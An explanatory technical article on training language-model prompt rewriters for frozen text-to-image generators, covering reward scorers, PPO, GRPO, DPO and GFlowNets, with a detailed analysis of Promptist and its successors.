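# Learning to rewrite prompts instead of fine-tuning the image generator

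## Image generators, prompts and the two places to apply training

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3 or Qwen-Image, is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The first picture often has a flaw, such as a missing object, the wrong number of objects or a dull look. Developers who want pictures that people like better can apply training in two places. They can fine-tune the generator, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until the same prompt gives a better picture. Or they can leave the generator unchanged and train a language model to reword the prompt before the generator receives it.

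The user prompt is the text the user typed, the rewriter is the language model that rewrites it, and the rewrite is the rewriter's output. Companies often call the rewriter a prompt enhancer, or PE. A frozen generator is one whose weights stay fixed while something else is trained.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how rewording can change a prompt. A generator received the prompt "four brown monkeys" and drew three. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, then wrote a more explicit prompt describing a family of four brown monkeys sitting on a mossy log in golden sunset light. The user had already specified the number four, but the model added the log and the sunset.

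### From noise to a picture

Most leading generators learn by flow matching, according to Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, a study of how to build such systems. During training, a program takes an image (usually in compressed form) and blends it with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) · image + t · noise, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the image's caption. Training pushes its output towards the "velocity", which is the difference noise − image and gives the direction of the straight line from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes small steps backwards along the predicted velocity until t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 steps by default. Only the starting noise is random, so the same noise and prompt give the same image.

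Older diffusion models work on a similar idea. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) describes a fixed process that gradually adds noise to an image and a network that learns to undo it. Most popular samplers for these models draw fresh noise at every step, which matters for reinforcement learning.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that converts words into vectors. The generator uses these vectors at every step from noise to picture. Early generators mostly used the text encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images and text. Later ones used the language model T5, and many recent ones use a full language model. CLIP's encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it cuts off long rewrites. Generators also amplify the prompt's influence through classifier-free guidance. At each step,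 the program computes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference. Zeng and colleagues set the guidance scale, which controls the amount of exaggeration, to 12.

### Captions and requests

An image generator learns which pictures go with text like its training captions, but people write differently when they ask for a picture.

Captions from the web described images poorly. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh et al., 2023), the DALL-E 3 paper, shows a photograph of a bathtub captioned with a scrap of advertising for a plumbing retailer. Betker and colleagues trained a captioning model to write long descriptions instead, and its paragraph on the bathtub covered the wooden wall, three pendant lights and a potted plant. Captions written by such models made up 95% of DALL-E 3's training text. The practice has since spread. *Lens*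 (2026) includes the instruction used to generate its captions, which specifies a paragraph of up to 500 words, "comprehensive and accurate enough to reconstruct the image visually".

A generator trained on long captions comes to depend on long prompts. Betker and colleagues give the extreme example of a generator whose training captions all began with a space, which would not work properly on prompts without one. To address this dependence, they had GPT-4 expand short prompts into long ones before generation.

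Zeng and colleagues measured the effect by training otherwise identical generators on short captions, long captions and mixtures. They tested the generators on GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and places. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training captions | Short prompt | Same prompt repeated 12 times | Prompt expanded by a language model |
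|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Long only | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

Repeating a prompt twelve times adds no information about the scene, yet it nearly triples the score of the generator trained on long captions. Length must therefore account for much of that generator's trouble with short prompts. Length can't be the whole explanation, since expanding prompts with a language model also helps the generator trained only on short captions. These experiments were small and used a single image collection, and the language model had no special training in expanding prompts.

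Human judges have found a gap in the same direction. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), they accepted 73.1% of the images that FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, made from the original GenEval prompts and 95.3% of those it made from expanded versions. A rewriter therefore helps partly by giving the generator the kind of text it was trained on.

### Putting a number on an image

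Training either the image generator or the prompt rewriter requires a reward, which is a number assigned to each image. The goal of training is to raise that number. People can't rate millions of images, so developers use automatic scorers.

CLIP supplies the simplest one. It has an image encoder as well as a text encoder, and its training placed matching images and texts close together in one space of vectors. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector u and the text's vector v:

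CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

When the text is the user's prompt, this score measures relevance: how well the image matches what the user typed, regardless of the rewrite. CLIP is weak on counting. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) found that an object detector agreed with human annotators 22 percentage points more often than CLIP did on counting.

An aesthetic score predicts how attractive people would find an image. The LAION aesthetics predictor, which Black and colleagues used, is a linear model on top of CLIP's image vectors, fitted to 176,000 human ratings. The highest-rated images in that data were mostly artwork, so the predictor tends to score artwork higher. *ReNO* (2024) notes that an improved version of the predictor takes no prompt as input, so an image of three monkeys at sunset isn't marked down if the prompt asked for four.

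Preference models such as ImageReward, PickScore and the HPS series are meant to measure how much people like an image overall. Annotators compare images made from the same prompt, and a model learns to output a score that reproduces their choices. Ghosh and colleagues object that this single number mixes beauty, realism and faithfulness to the prompt. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Qwen-Image-PE* that neither PickScore nor HPSv3 gives separate feedback on things like lighting or composition.

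Vision-language models can also act as judges. In 2023 Black and colleagues had one describe each image, then scored how closely the description matched the prompt. VQAScore, the method from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), uses one question that contains the whole prompt. TIFA splits the prompt into small questions ("Are there four monkeys?") and checks each answer. Kamath and colleagues compared these methods on the same vision-language model, measuring how often each scored a correct image above an incorrect one. The rate was 92.4% for VQAScore, 91.6% for TIFA and 94.5% for their own variant, Soft-TIFA.

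Many papers report results on GenEval, a set of 553 prompts that Ghosh and colleagues wrote from templates such as "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s". The prompts cover six tasks: one object, two objects, counting, colour, relative position, and two objects with a different colour each. An object detector finds the objects and their outlines. For colour, the program greys out the background and uses CLIP to classify the object's colour from a list of candidates. An image passes only if every element is right. In 2023 the verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% at which annotators matched each other.

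That agreement has not lasted. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human annotations and found that GenEval now scores newer generators too low. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 75.4% from GenEval and 93.1% from people. *EPIC* (2026) reports an audit of 227 images that GenEval had failed, in which GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be correct. Papers often announce gains of two or three points on GenEval, but differences that small mean little for current generators. This error is far too small to explain the 56-point gap that Zeng and colleagues found between short and expanded prompts. GenEval 2, which replaces GenEval, combines up to ten requirements in a prompt, and the best of the eight generators in the original study got only 35.8% of prompts fully right.

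### Reinforcement learning for a rewriter

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. Here the policy, the model that chooses what to do, is the rewriter. Given the user prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it produces a complete rewrite by sampling one token at a time. The frozen generator then makes an image from the rewrite, and a scorer returns a reward. This whole sequence is called a rollout. The training algorithm adjusts the rewriter's weights to make the token choices in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable.

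*Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (Hao, Chi and colleagues, 2022) sets up the problem this way for its rewriter, Promptist. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same loop with a newer language model and newer scorers. The loop needs only the images the generator returns, not access to its weights.

A model under pressure to raise a score tends to find outputs that score well for bad reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual protection is a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the trained model moves away from a reference model, typically a copy from before reinforcement learning began. For a user prompt x and a rewrite y, the deduction is

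β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the rewrite, and β sets the strength. If training has made a rewrite ten times as probable as it was, and β is 0.1, the deduction is about 0.23. Averaged over rollouts, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a generator is fine-tuned without the penalty. With PickScore as the reward, the images collapsed into a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. With GenEval as the reward, the GenEval score was the same with or without the penalty, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it.

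Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of three algorithms that recur in this literature. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and updates the policy according to the advantage, which is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. PPO also clips the update. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the rollout, moving it further in the favoured direction no longer increases the training objective.

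Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group itself:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Four rewrites with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. Basic DPO needs no separate reward model and no new rollouts during training.

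### The same tools on the generator's weights

Reinforcement learning can also change the generator, if each denoising step is treated as a decision. Black and colleagues did this in 2023 with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). The action at each step is the slightly cleaner image, and the reward arrives only with the finished picture. Because their sampler adds fresh noise at every step, the program can compute each action's probability exactly, and PPO's clipping still works. Flow matching adds no randomness after the start, so the algorithm can't explore different steps. Flow-GRPO, by Liu and colleagues, replaces the fixed path with a random one that has the same distribution of noisy images at every t, then applies GRPO to groups of images from one prompt. Cutting the steps per image from 40 to 10 during training made it more than four times faster, and they kept 40 for normal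 use. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

### The argument for rewriting

Although fine-tuning works, there is a case for training a rewriter instead, based on five premises. The first three must hold for rewriting to help users at all, and the last two are reasons to prefer it to fine-tuning.

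1. A better prompt exists for the frozen generator. For a typical user prompt, there is some other wording from which the generator, exactly as it stands, makes a picture that the user would like clearly better.
2. The reward tracks what users want. When training raises the score, it also raises the quality of the pictures as the people who asked for them would judge it.
3. The rewrite keeps the request intact. It may settle what the user left open, such as the lighting, but everything the user asked for survives, and the additions are ones that the user would accept.
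4. The whole is cheaper. Training a rewriter, and then running it on every user prompt, costs less than fine-tuning the generator for a similar gain.
5. Developers can train the rewriter and the generator apart. A team can train a rewriter against a fixed generator, and later work on one of the two does not undo the gains from the other.

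## Promptist: reinforcement learning applied to the prompt

Hao and colleagues at Microsoft introduced Promptist in December 2022 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023. Its language model, image generator and scorers are now obsolete, but later rewriters still follow its two-stage training plan. The rewriter first learns to imitate prompts by experienced users, then improves by trial and error on the images its own rewrites produce.

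In 2022, experienced users of Stable Diffusion ended their prompts with keywords such as "highly detailed", "8k" and "artstation", a website where professional artists show their work. *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (Pavlichenko, Zhdanov and Ustalov, 2022) automated the search for good keywords. People judged the images, and a genetic algorithm proposed new sets of keywords by repeatedly recombining the best ones so far. A fixed set is easy to use, but it stays the same whatever the user asks for. Promptist chooses its additions for each prompt. Given "A rabbit is wearing a space suit", it kept the sentence and added "digital Art, Greg rutkowski, Trending cinematographic artstation". Greg Rutkowski is a fantasy painter whose name was then popular in prompts.

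### Stage one: imitating experienced users

Imitation requires pairs: a plain prompt for the rewriter to read and an expert prompt for it to reproduce. Hao and colleagues took 90,000 expert prompts from Lexica, a website of Stable Diffusion images and the prompts behind them. Nobody had recorded what a novice would have typed instead, so they worked backwards. An expert prompt usually opens with its main content and continues with modifiers that set the style. From each one they made four plain prompts. For an invented expert prompt, "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting, dramatic, artstation", the four might be:

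- the main content alone ("a lighthouse in a storm")
- the main content with some of the modifiers, picked at random ("a lighthouse in a storm, dramatic")
- a rephrasing of the main content ("a storm rages around a lighthouse")
- a rephrasing of the whole prompt ("a dramatic oil painting of a lighthouse in a storm")

An OpenAI language model, text-davinci-002, did the rephrasing. The result was 360,000 pairs.

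The rewriter was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Supervised fine-tuning adjusted its weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the plain prompt, yₜ is token number t of the expert prompt, and π is the probability that the rewriter gives to that token. The loss falls as the rewriter gives more probability to what the expert wrote.

Training on a variety of plain prompts helped. A version that Hao and colleagues trained without the extra kinds earned lower rewards, both on Lexica prompts kept out of training and on captions from COCO, a dataset of photographs with one-sentence descriptions written by people.

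In half of the pairs, the main content reappears word for word in the expert prompt. Copying the prompt and adding modifiers is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss, and Promptist seems to have learned little else. In the four examples that Hao and colleagues print, it keeps the user's words and only adds tags at the end. *VisualPrompter* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also tested Promptist and found that it could not modify the original description. A phrase that the generator renders incorrectly therefore stays in the prompt.

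### Stage two: learning from the images

Stage one uses no images, so the rewriter learns what experts write, including any habits that don't improve the picture. The reinforcement learning stage trains the rewriter on a score instead of an expert's prompt, so it needs only plain prompts. Hao and colleagues took these from sources that included COCO captions and DiffusionDB, a large collection of prompts people had given to Stable Diffusion.

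The rewriter chooses one token at a time from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, until it picks the end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The frozen generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, makes an image for the program to score only after the rewrite is complete. A 30-token rewrite therefore takes 30 decisions but receives a single reward, which PPO uses to update the rewriter.

The rewriter can learn only from the rewrites it generates. Ordinary beam search builds several candidates and keeps the most probable ones, which often differ by only a word or two. Hao and colleagues used diverse beam search, which penalises a candidate for making the same choices as the others. They also used a random length limit between 15 and 75 tokens, so that the rewriter produced both short and long versions. The maximum of 75 is close to the 77-token limit of Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder.

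Each image depends partly on random starting noise, so a good rewrite can produce a poor picture by chance. To reduce this effect, the program made three images from each prompt and averaged their rewards. Averaging over three independent images cuts the standard deviation to 1/√3, or about 58%, of its value for a single image. Generating the images made this stage use far more compute than imitation. It took two and a half days on 32 GPUs, compared with three hours on four.

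The public release, Microsoft's *Promptist*, leaves out the exploration. It adds the word "Rephrase:" to the user prompt, runs ordinary beam search with eight candidates and returns the top one, so the same user prompt always gets the same rewrite.

### The reward

For a user prompt x and a rewrite y, the reward has three parts:

reward = [A(image from y) − A(image from x)] + min(20 · CLIP(x, image from y) − 5.6, 0) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

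A is the aesthetic score, and the first part is its gain over an image from the unaltered user prompt. Without the subtraction, the rewriter would get credit for the user's choice of subject, because some subjects score higher than others whatever the wording. A portrait might outscore a wet roof.

The second part is based on the relevance score, which compares the image with the user's prompt. If it compared the image with the rewrite instead, a rewriter could turn a request for a dog into a prompt about a wolf, get a good picture of a wolf and not be penalized.

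This part can only reduce the reward. At a CLIP score of 0.28, 20 × 0.28 − 5.6 is exactly zero. At 0.26 the deduction is 0.4, and at 0.24 it is 0.8. At 0.30 the expression gives +0.4, but this part is capped at zero. Above 0.28, a closer match therefore adds nothing, and the rewriter can raise its reward only through the aesthetic score or a smaller KL penalty.

Hao and colleagues wanted images to meet a standard of relevance first and be improved for beauty after that. Without the cap, raising the CLIP score from 0.28 to 0.33 would add a full point to the reward, more than Promptist's whole average gain in aesthetic score. Training would then push the rewriter strongly toward higher CLIP scores, which are unreliable on matters such as counting. The threshold also happens to equal the average CLIP score of images made from unaltered DiffusionDB prompts, so an image passes if it fits the request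 about as well as a user could expect without a rewriter.

Below the threshold, the rewriter can trade relevance for aesthetic quality at a fixed rate. Each 0.01 drop in the CLIP score lowers the reward by 0.2, which a 0.2 rise in the aesthetic score offsets. If the aesthetic score rises by 0.79, the CLIP score can fall to just over 0.24 before the reward turns negative.

The third part is the KL penalty, which penalizes the rewriter for drifting from the imitation-trained model from stage one. Hao and colleagues set its coefficient, β, to 0.2. This keeps the rewriter fairly close to the style of Lexica prompts, regardless of how the images look.

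### A worked example

On DiffusionDB, images from the user prompts averaged 5.47 on the aesthetic score and 0.28 on CLIP. Images from Promptist's rewrites averaged 6.26 and 0.26. Leaving out the KL penalty, as the published results do, the reward for these averages is:

- aesthetic gain: 6.26 − 5.47 = +0.79
- relevance: 20 × 0.26 − 5.6 = −0.40
- total: +0.39

Prompts by human experts averaged 5.87 and 0.26 on the same data. Their aesthetic gain of 0.40 exactly cancels the relevance deduction of 0.40.

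Hao and colleagues report a gain of 0.36 for Promptist, which is close to the 0.39 above but calculated differently. They subtract the average reward of the user prompts (−0.30) from that of Promptist's rewrites (0.06).

An unaltered prompt has a negative reward because the cap on the CLIP term applies to each image separately. The prompt's aesthetic gain over itself is zero on average, and its average CLIP score of 0.28 would bring no deduction if the cap were applied to the average. However, images that score above 0.28 get no credit to offset those that score below it. For example, two images with CLIP scores of 0.31 and 0.25 average 0.28, but the first receives no bonus and the second a deduction of 0.6, so the average deduction is 0.3. Applying the cap after averaging always gives a reward at least as high as the true one.

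The same applies to the rewrites. If the published averages all come from the same images, an aesthetic gain of 0.79 and a reward of 0.06 imply an average relevance deduction of 0.73, not 0.40. The user prompts already had a deduction of 0.30, so rewriting added 0.43. By this calculation, the loss of relevance offset more than half of Promptist's aesthetic gain.

Hao and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning raised the average CLIP relevance score from 0.25 after imitation to 0.26. Because these averages are rounded to two decimal places, the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02. Hao and colleagues also describe images scoring around 0.26 as relevant enough, although their reward still deducts 0.4 at that level.

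### Imitation, fixed tags and reinforcement learning

Hao and colleagues compared Promptist with its own first stage, with prompts by human experts and with six fixed groups of popular tags. These are the average rewards for Stable Diffusion v1.4, with three of the six groups:

| Prompt given to the generator | DiffusionDB | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| User prompt + "highly detailed, elegant, smooth" | −0.31 | −0.41 |
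| User prompt + "digital painting, intricate, fantasy" | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| User prompt + "artstation, highly detailed, elegant" | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Human expert's prompt | −0.21 | – |
| Rewrite after imitation only | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Promptist's rewrite | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Imitation alone gained 0.29 over the user prompt on DiffusionDB, and reinforcement learning raised that gain to 0.36, a 24% increase. On COCO, reinforcement learning raised the gain from 0.28 to 0.48, a 71% increase.

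Hao and colleagues attribute the larger increase to exploration. COCO captions are plain sentences, unlike anything on Lexica, so imitation had not prepared the rewriter for them. That is plausible, but the full model had also trained on COCO captions other than those in the test during stage two, and the imitation-only model had not. Lexica prompts test generalisation more fairly because stage two did not use them. On Lexica, reinforcement learning increased the gain by 31% for prompts cut down to their main content and by 127% for rephrasings of whole expert prompts.

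The 24% figure also looks fragile. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, a close relative of v1.4, Promptist's average reward on DiffusionDB was again 0.06, but the imitation-only model's was −0.16, so reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain. Reinforcement learning helped in every comparison, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on how well the imitation-only model does.

Fixed tags did surprisingly well on DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts typed by Stable Diffusion users. Adding "artstation, highly detailed, elegant" to every prompt worked as well as the imitation-trained rewriter and achieved about five-sixths of Promptist's measured gain, without any training. On COCO, no group of tags achieved half of Promptist's gain. Hao and colleagues conclude that fixed tags are too unreliable across kinds of prompt, and the COCO results support this.

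Two of the groups share "highly detailed" and "elegant", but one adds "artstation" and the other adds "smooth". The group with "artstation" gained 0.30 on DiffusionDB, while the group with "smooth" lost 0.01. "Smooth" may do some harm, but "artstation", the name of an art website, probably accounts for most of the difference. Aesthetic predictors of this kind tend to favour artwork, so a tag that makes the picture look like professional digital art is an efficient way to raise the score.

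Short prompts improved the most. The average reward rose by 0.46 for user prompts of up to ten tokens, from −0.48 to −0.02, and by 0.28 for prompts of more than 40 tokens, from −0.22 to 0.06. Hao and colleagues also sorted the prompts into five groups by meaning, and the reward rose by between 0.33 and 0.50 in each group.

These results support the first premise of the case for rewriting, that a better prompt exists for the frozen generator, if "better" means scoring higher on the formula used to train the rewriter. They don't show whether people agree with those scores.

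### Human ratings

In a small test, Hao and colleagues made two images from each user prompt and two from its rewrite, and asked three annotators to rank the two sets. The annotators generally preferred the images from the rewrites. The rewrites also beat prompts written by human experts, but by a smaller margin. Hao and colleagues took this to mean that the aesthetic score measures quality "to some extent", and suggested putting human feedback directly into the reward.

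Only three people compared the images, and they judged which were more pleasing. They had not written the prompts, so they could not tell whether an image was what the prompt's writer had in mind. A photograph of wet roof tiles and a fantasy painting of a rainy town may both be pleasing, but the person who typed "The roof is wet from the rain" might have wanted only one of them.

*TIPO* (2024), which introduces a rival rewriter, reports a later comparison with more judges. More than 20 anonymous evaluators made about 1,500 pairwise comparisons. They preferred Promptist's images to those from the original prompt by 64 votes to 35, a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). Promptist also beat two other rewriters, PromptExtend by 80 to 41 and MagicPrompt by 34 to 14. TIPO beat the original prompt by a wider margin, 80 to 28. The images came from Illustrious and Stable Diffusion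 3.5 Medium, both newer than the generator Promptist trained with, so Promptist's tags evidently still appealed to people on other systems.

### Limits and successors

Hao and colleagues name the Lexica data as the main weakness. Most of its prompts contain at least one artist's name, which pushes the rewriter towards artwork and away from realistic photographs, and portraits are over-represented. They expected reinforcement learning to reduce the bias, but the aesthetic score probably worked against this because it also favours artwork. Promptist's additions to the COCO caption "Several railroad tracks with one train passing by" included "artstation" and "cgsociety", a computer-graphics community, even though COCO captions describe photographs.

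Promptist's immediate successors changed little. *NeuroPrompts* (2023) used the same two stages with more data, fine-tuning on 600,000 DiffusionDB prompts and then applying reinforcement learning to another 400,000. It made plain prompts by cutting each expert prompt at the first comma. It also gave the rewriter lists of approved keywords for categories such as style, artist and format. *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) kept PPO, the aesthetic gain and the capped CLIP score, and added a capped PickScore. Its rewriter also set the strength of each added modifier and the denoising steps during which it applied.

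The CLIP term has held up worst, because a single similarity score for the whole image can stay high when a detail is missing. Wu and colleagues instead had a vision-language model answer separate questions about each element of the user prompt. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, Promptist lowered the share of elements present from 67.5% to 65.1%, while the average aesthetic score rose from 5.30 to 5.93. The share fell in seven of the eight combinations of generator and benchmark they tested.

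Ye, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies*, respond by rebuilding Promptist with a stricter test of relevance. Their program, StruPO, breaks the user prompt into objects and relations, such as a tiger, a gold crown and the tiger wearing the crown. One vision model looks for each object in the image and another checks each relation, and their confidence scores form part of the reward. GRPO replaces PPO, and the rewriter can delete and reorder the user's words as well as add new ones. CLIP remains only as a secondary check on overall similarity.

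StruPO keeps much of Promptist's 2022 design, including the aesthetic predictor. It learns first from 72,000 Lexica prompts and plain versions made from them, then from images generated by a frozen Stable Diffusion v1.5. It scores those images against the user's request, averages the scores of three images per rewrite, and applies a KL penalty that keeps the rewriter close to its imitation-trained version.

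## How later rewriters are trained

Promptist adds nearly the same phrases to very different prompts. Its training data and aesthetic score both encourage this, but so does the learning algorithm, because reinforcement learning tends to settle on whatever scored well early on. Researchers have since tried other algorithms, some to keep the rewritten prompts varied and others to use richer feedback.

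### The best rewriter under a KL penalty

For a user prompt x, training looks for the probabilities π that make the average reward, minus the average KL deduction, as large as possible:

Σ π(y|x) · R(x, y) − β · Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Both sums run over all possible rewrites y, and R is the reward before the deduction. Now define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R and putting the result into the first expression turns it into

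β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the rewriter. The KL divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π*. The ideal rewriter therefore takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose there are only three possible rewrites, and β is 0.2:

| Rewrite | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward/β) | Ideal probability |
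|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.65 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.22 |

B and C earn the same reward, so they keep their original ratio of three to one. A rewriter that always chose B would get a slightly higher average reward than the ideal mixture (0.50 instead of 0.45), but its KL deduction would also be higher (0.24 instead of 0.11). Its total would be 0.26 instead of 0.34. With these settings, a rewriter that always gives the same answer is not optimal.

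### How the variety disappears

A small β can destroy the variety. Suppose that C's reward is 0.55 instead of 0.50, a difference that could easily come from the random starting noise of a few images. The ideal probabilities then depend heavily on β:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Imperfect optimisation can have the same effect at any β. The rewriter learns only from rewrites it has sampled, and four samples from the reference model miss C 66% of the time. If B is sampled and scores well, its probability rises, and C's falls because the probabilities must add up to 1, so C is sampled even less often. The KL penalty should raise C's probability again, but training programs usually estimate the penalty from the sampled rewrites too.

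Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, found that Promptist had collapsed in this way. To show how little was left, they built a rival that needs no model at all. It attaches one of Promptist's most frequent endings, such as a list running from "highly detailed, digital painting" to the names of two artists, to whatever the user typed. They compared these methods and their own, PAG, on COCO captions and on very short prompts written by ChatGPT:

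| Method | COCO: reward | COCO: variety | Short prompts: reward | Short prompts: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Promptist | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Promptist's frequent endings | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| PAG | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

The fixed endings beat Promptist on both sets, although Promptist kept a small lead on prompts from Lexica and DiffusionDB. Variety is the average difference in meaning between 16 rewrites of one prompt, measured with an embedding model. The reward is Promptist's formula without the KL penalty, applied to the best of the 16. Scoring only the best rewrite favours varied rewriters, since 16 near-copies give hardly more chances of a high score than one. It also explains why Promptist scores 0.65 on COCO here and only 0.10 in the original experiments.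 A user who receives a single rewrite would see smaller differences between the methods.

Promptist's β was 0.2, as in the example above, so too weak a penalty is not the obvious culprit. Imperfect optimisation seems likelier.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

PAG (Prompt Adaptation with GFlowNets) trains the rewriter as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to a given weight. Yun and colleagues use π_ref(y|x) · exp(R/β) as the weight, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet would be the ideal rewriter π*. PPO has the same optimum in theory, but its updates push towards high rewards, whereas a GFlowNet's training error also grows when the network produces a good rewrite too rarely.

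A rewriter chooses one token at a time, but the weights belong to complete rewrites. A GFlowNet connects the two with a quantity called flow. The flow through an unfinished rewrite is the total weight of all the complete rewrites that begin with it. In the three-rewrite example, suppose A begins with "photo", and B and C with "painting". The flow through "photo" is 0.60 and the flow through "painting" is 3.65 + 1.22 = 4.87. A rewriter that picks each word in proportion to flow chooses "painting" 89% of the time, and then picks B over C three times out of four. This gives B and C their ideal probabilities of 0.67 and 0.22.

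Real rewrites are far too numerous to add up, so a second network estimates the flow F. For an unfinished rewrite s and a next token a, correct estimates satisfy

F(s) · π(a|s) = F(s followed by a).

Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. Yun and colleagues kept Promptist's GPT-2 rewriter, its imitation stage and its frozen generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4. For each training example, the program then does the following:

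1. It picks one of two sources at random. Half the time the rewriter produces a new rewrite, the generator makes images from it, and the program computes its weight and stores it. The other half of the time the program takes a stored rewrite, choosing those with high weights more often.
2. It updates the rewriter and the flow network to reduce the squared difference at every token.
3. After every 2,000 of the 10,000 training steps, it resets the last layer of the flow network to random values.

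The resets address a problem that Yun and colleagues found in plain GFlowNets, which also collapsed. As training went on, more of the network's units became dormant, producing almost no output whatever the input, and the network gradually lost its ability to learn from unfamiliar rewrites.

PAG also spreads the feedback over the tokens. The reward arrives only when the image is finished, but the reference model's probability for each token is available immediately. PAG applies that part of the weight token by token and leaves only the factor exp(R/β) until the image is finished.

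These additions matter more than the switch to GFlowNets. On COCO, the full method reached a reward of 0.88 and a variety of 0.32. Without the resets, reward fell to 0.70 and variety to 0.27. Removing the token-by-token feedback instead lowered them to 0.56 and 0.16, and removing the preference for high-weight stored rewrites lowered them to 0.30 and 0.22. Yun and colleagues also tried values of β from 0.01 to 0.2. The choice made little difference until β became too small and the rewriter collapsed, as the formula predicts.

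Most of the added variety was in the prompts rather than the images. When Yun and colleagues measured how much the COCO images differed from one another, PAG scored 0.21, compared with 0.19 for Promptist and 0.20 for imitation alone.

### Learning from ranked pairs

PPO and PAG both need a score for each image. A vision-language model can supply one, but its scores for single images are noisy, and deciding which of two images is better is often easier. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only these comparisons.

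DPO rests on the same formula for π*. Solving it for the reward gives R = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. The last term is the same for every rewrite of a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. For B and A in the example,

0.2 · [ log(0.67/0.30) − log(0.11/0.60) ] = 0.5,

which is exactly the gap between their rewards. A rewriter's own probabilities therefore imply a reward gap for any two rewrites. DPO adjusts the probabilities until the implied gaps agree with the judge's choices. For a preferred rewrite w and a rejected rewrite l, it minimises

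loss = −log σ( β · log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β · log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a reward gap into a probability of winning.

*POET* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a rewriter at TikTok with repeated rounds of DPO. One version starts from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model roughly 600 times the size of Promptist's. In each round, the current rewriter produces several candidates for each user prompt, and the frozen generator makes one image from each. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares every pair of images in both orders and picks a winner or declares a tie on each of three criteria: image quality, overall agreement with the user prompt, and physical details such as counts and positions. Four candidates give 12 ordered pairs, and so 36 decisions across the three criteria. Each win adds a point to a candidate's score and each loss subtracts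 one. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred rewrite, the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected rewrite, and the program discards the rest.

Showing each pair in both orders cancels any bias towards the first image. But because each candidate has only one image, the votes can still be affected by luck in the starting noise.

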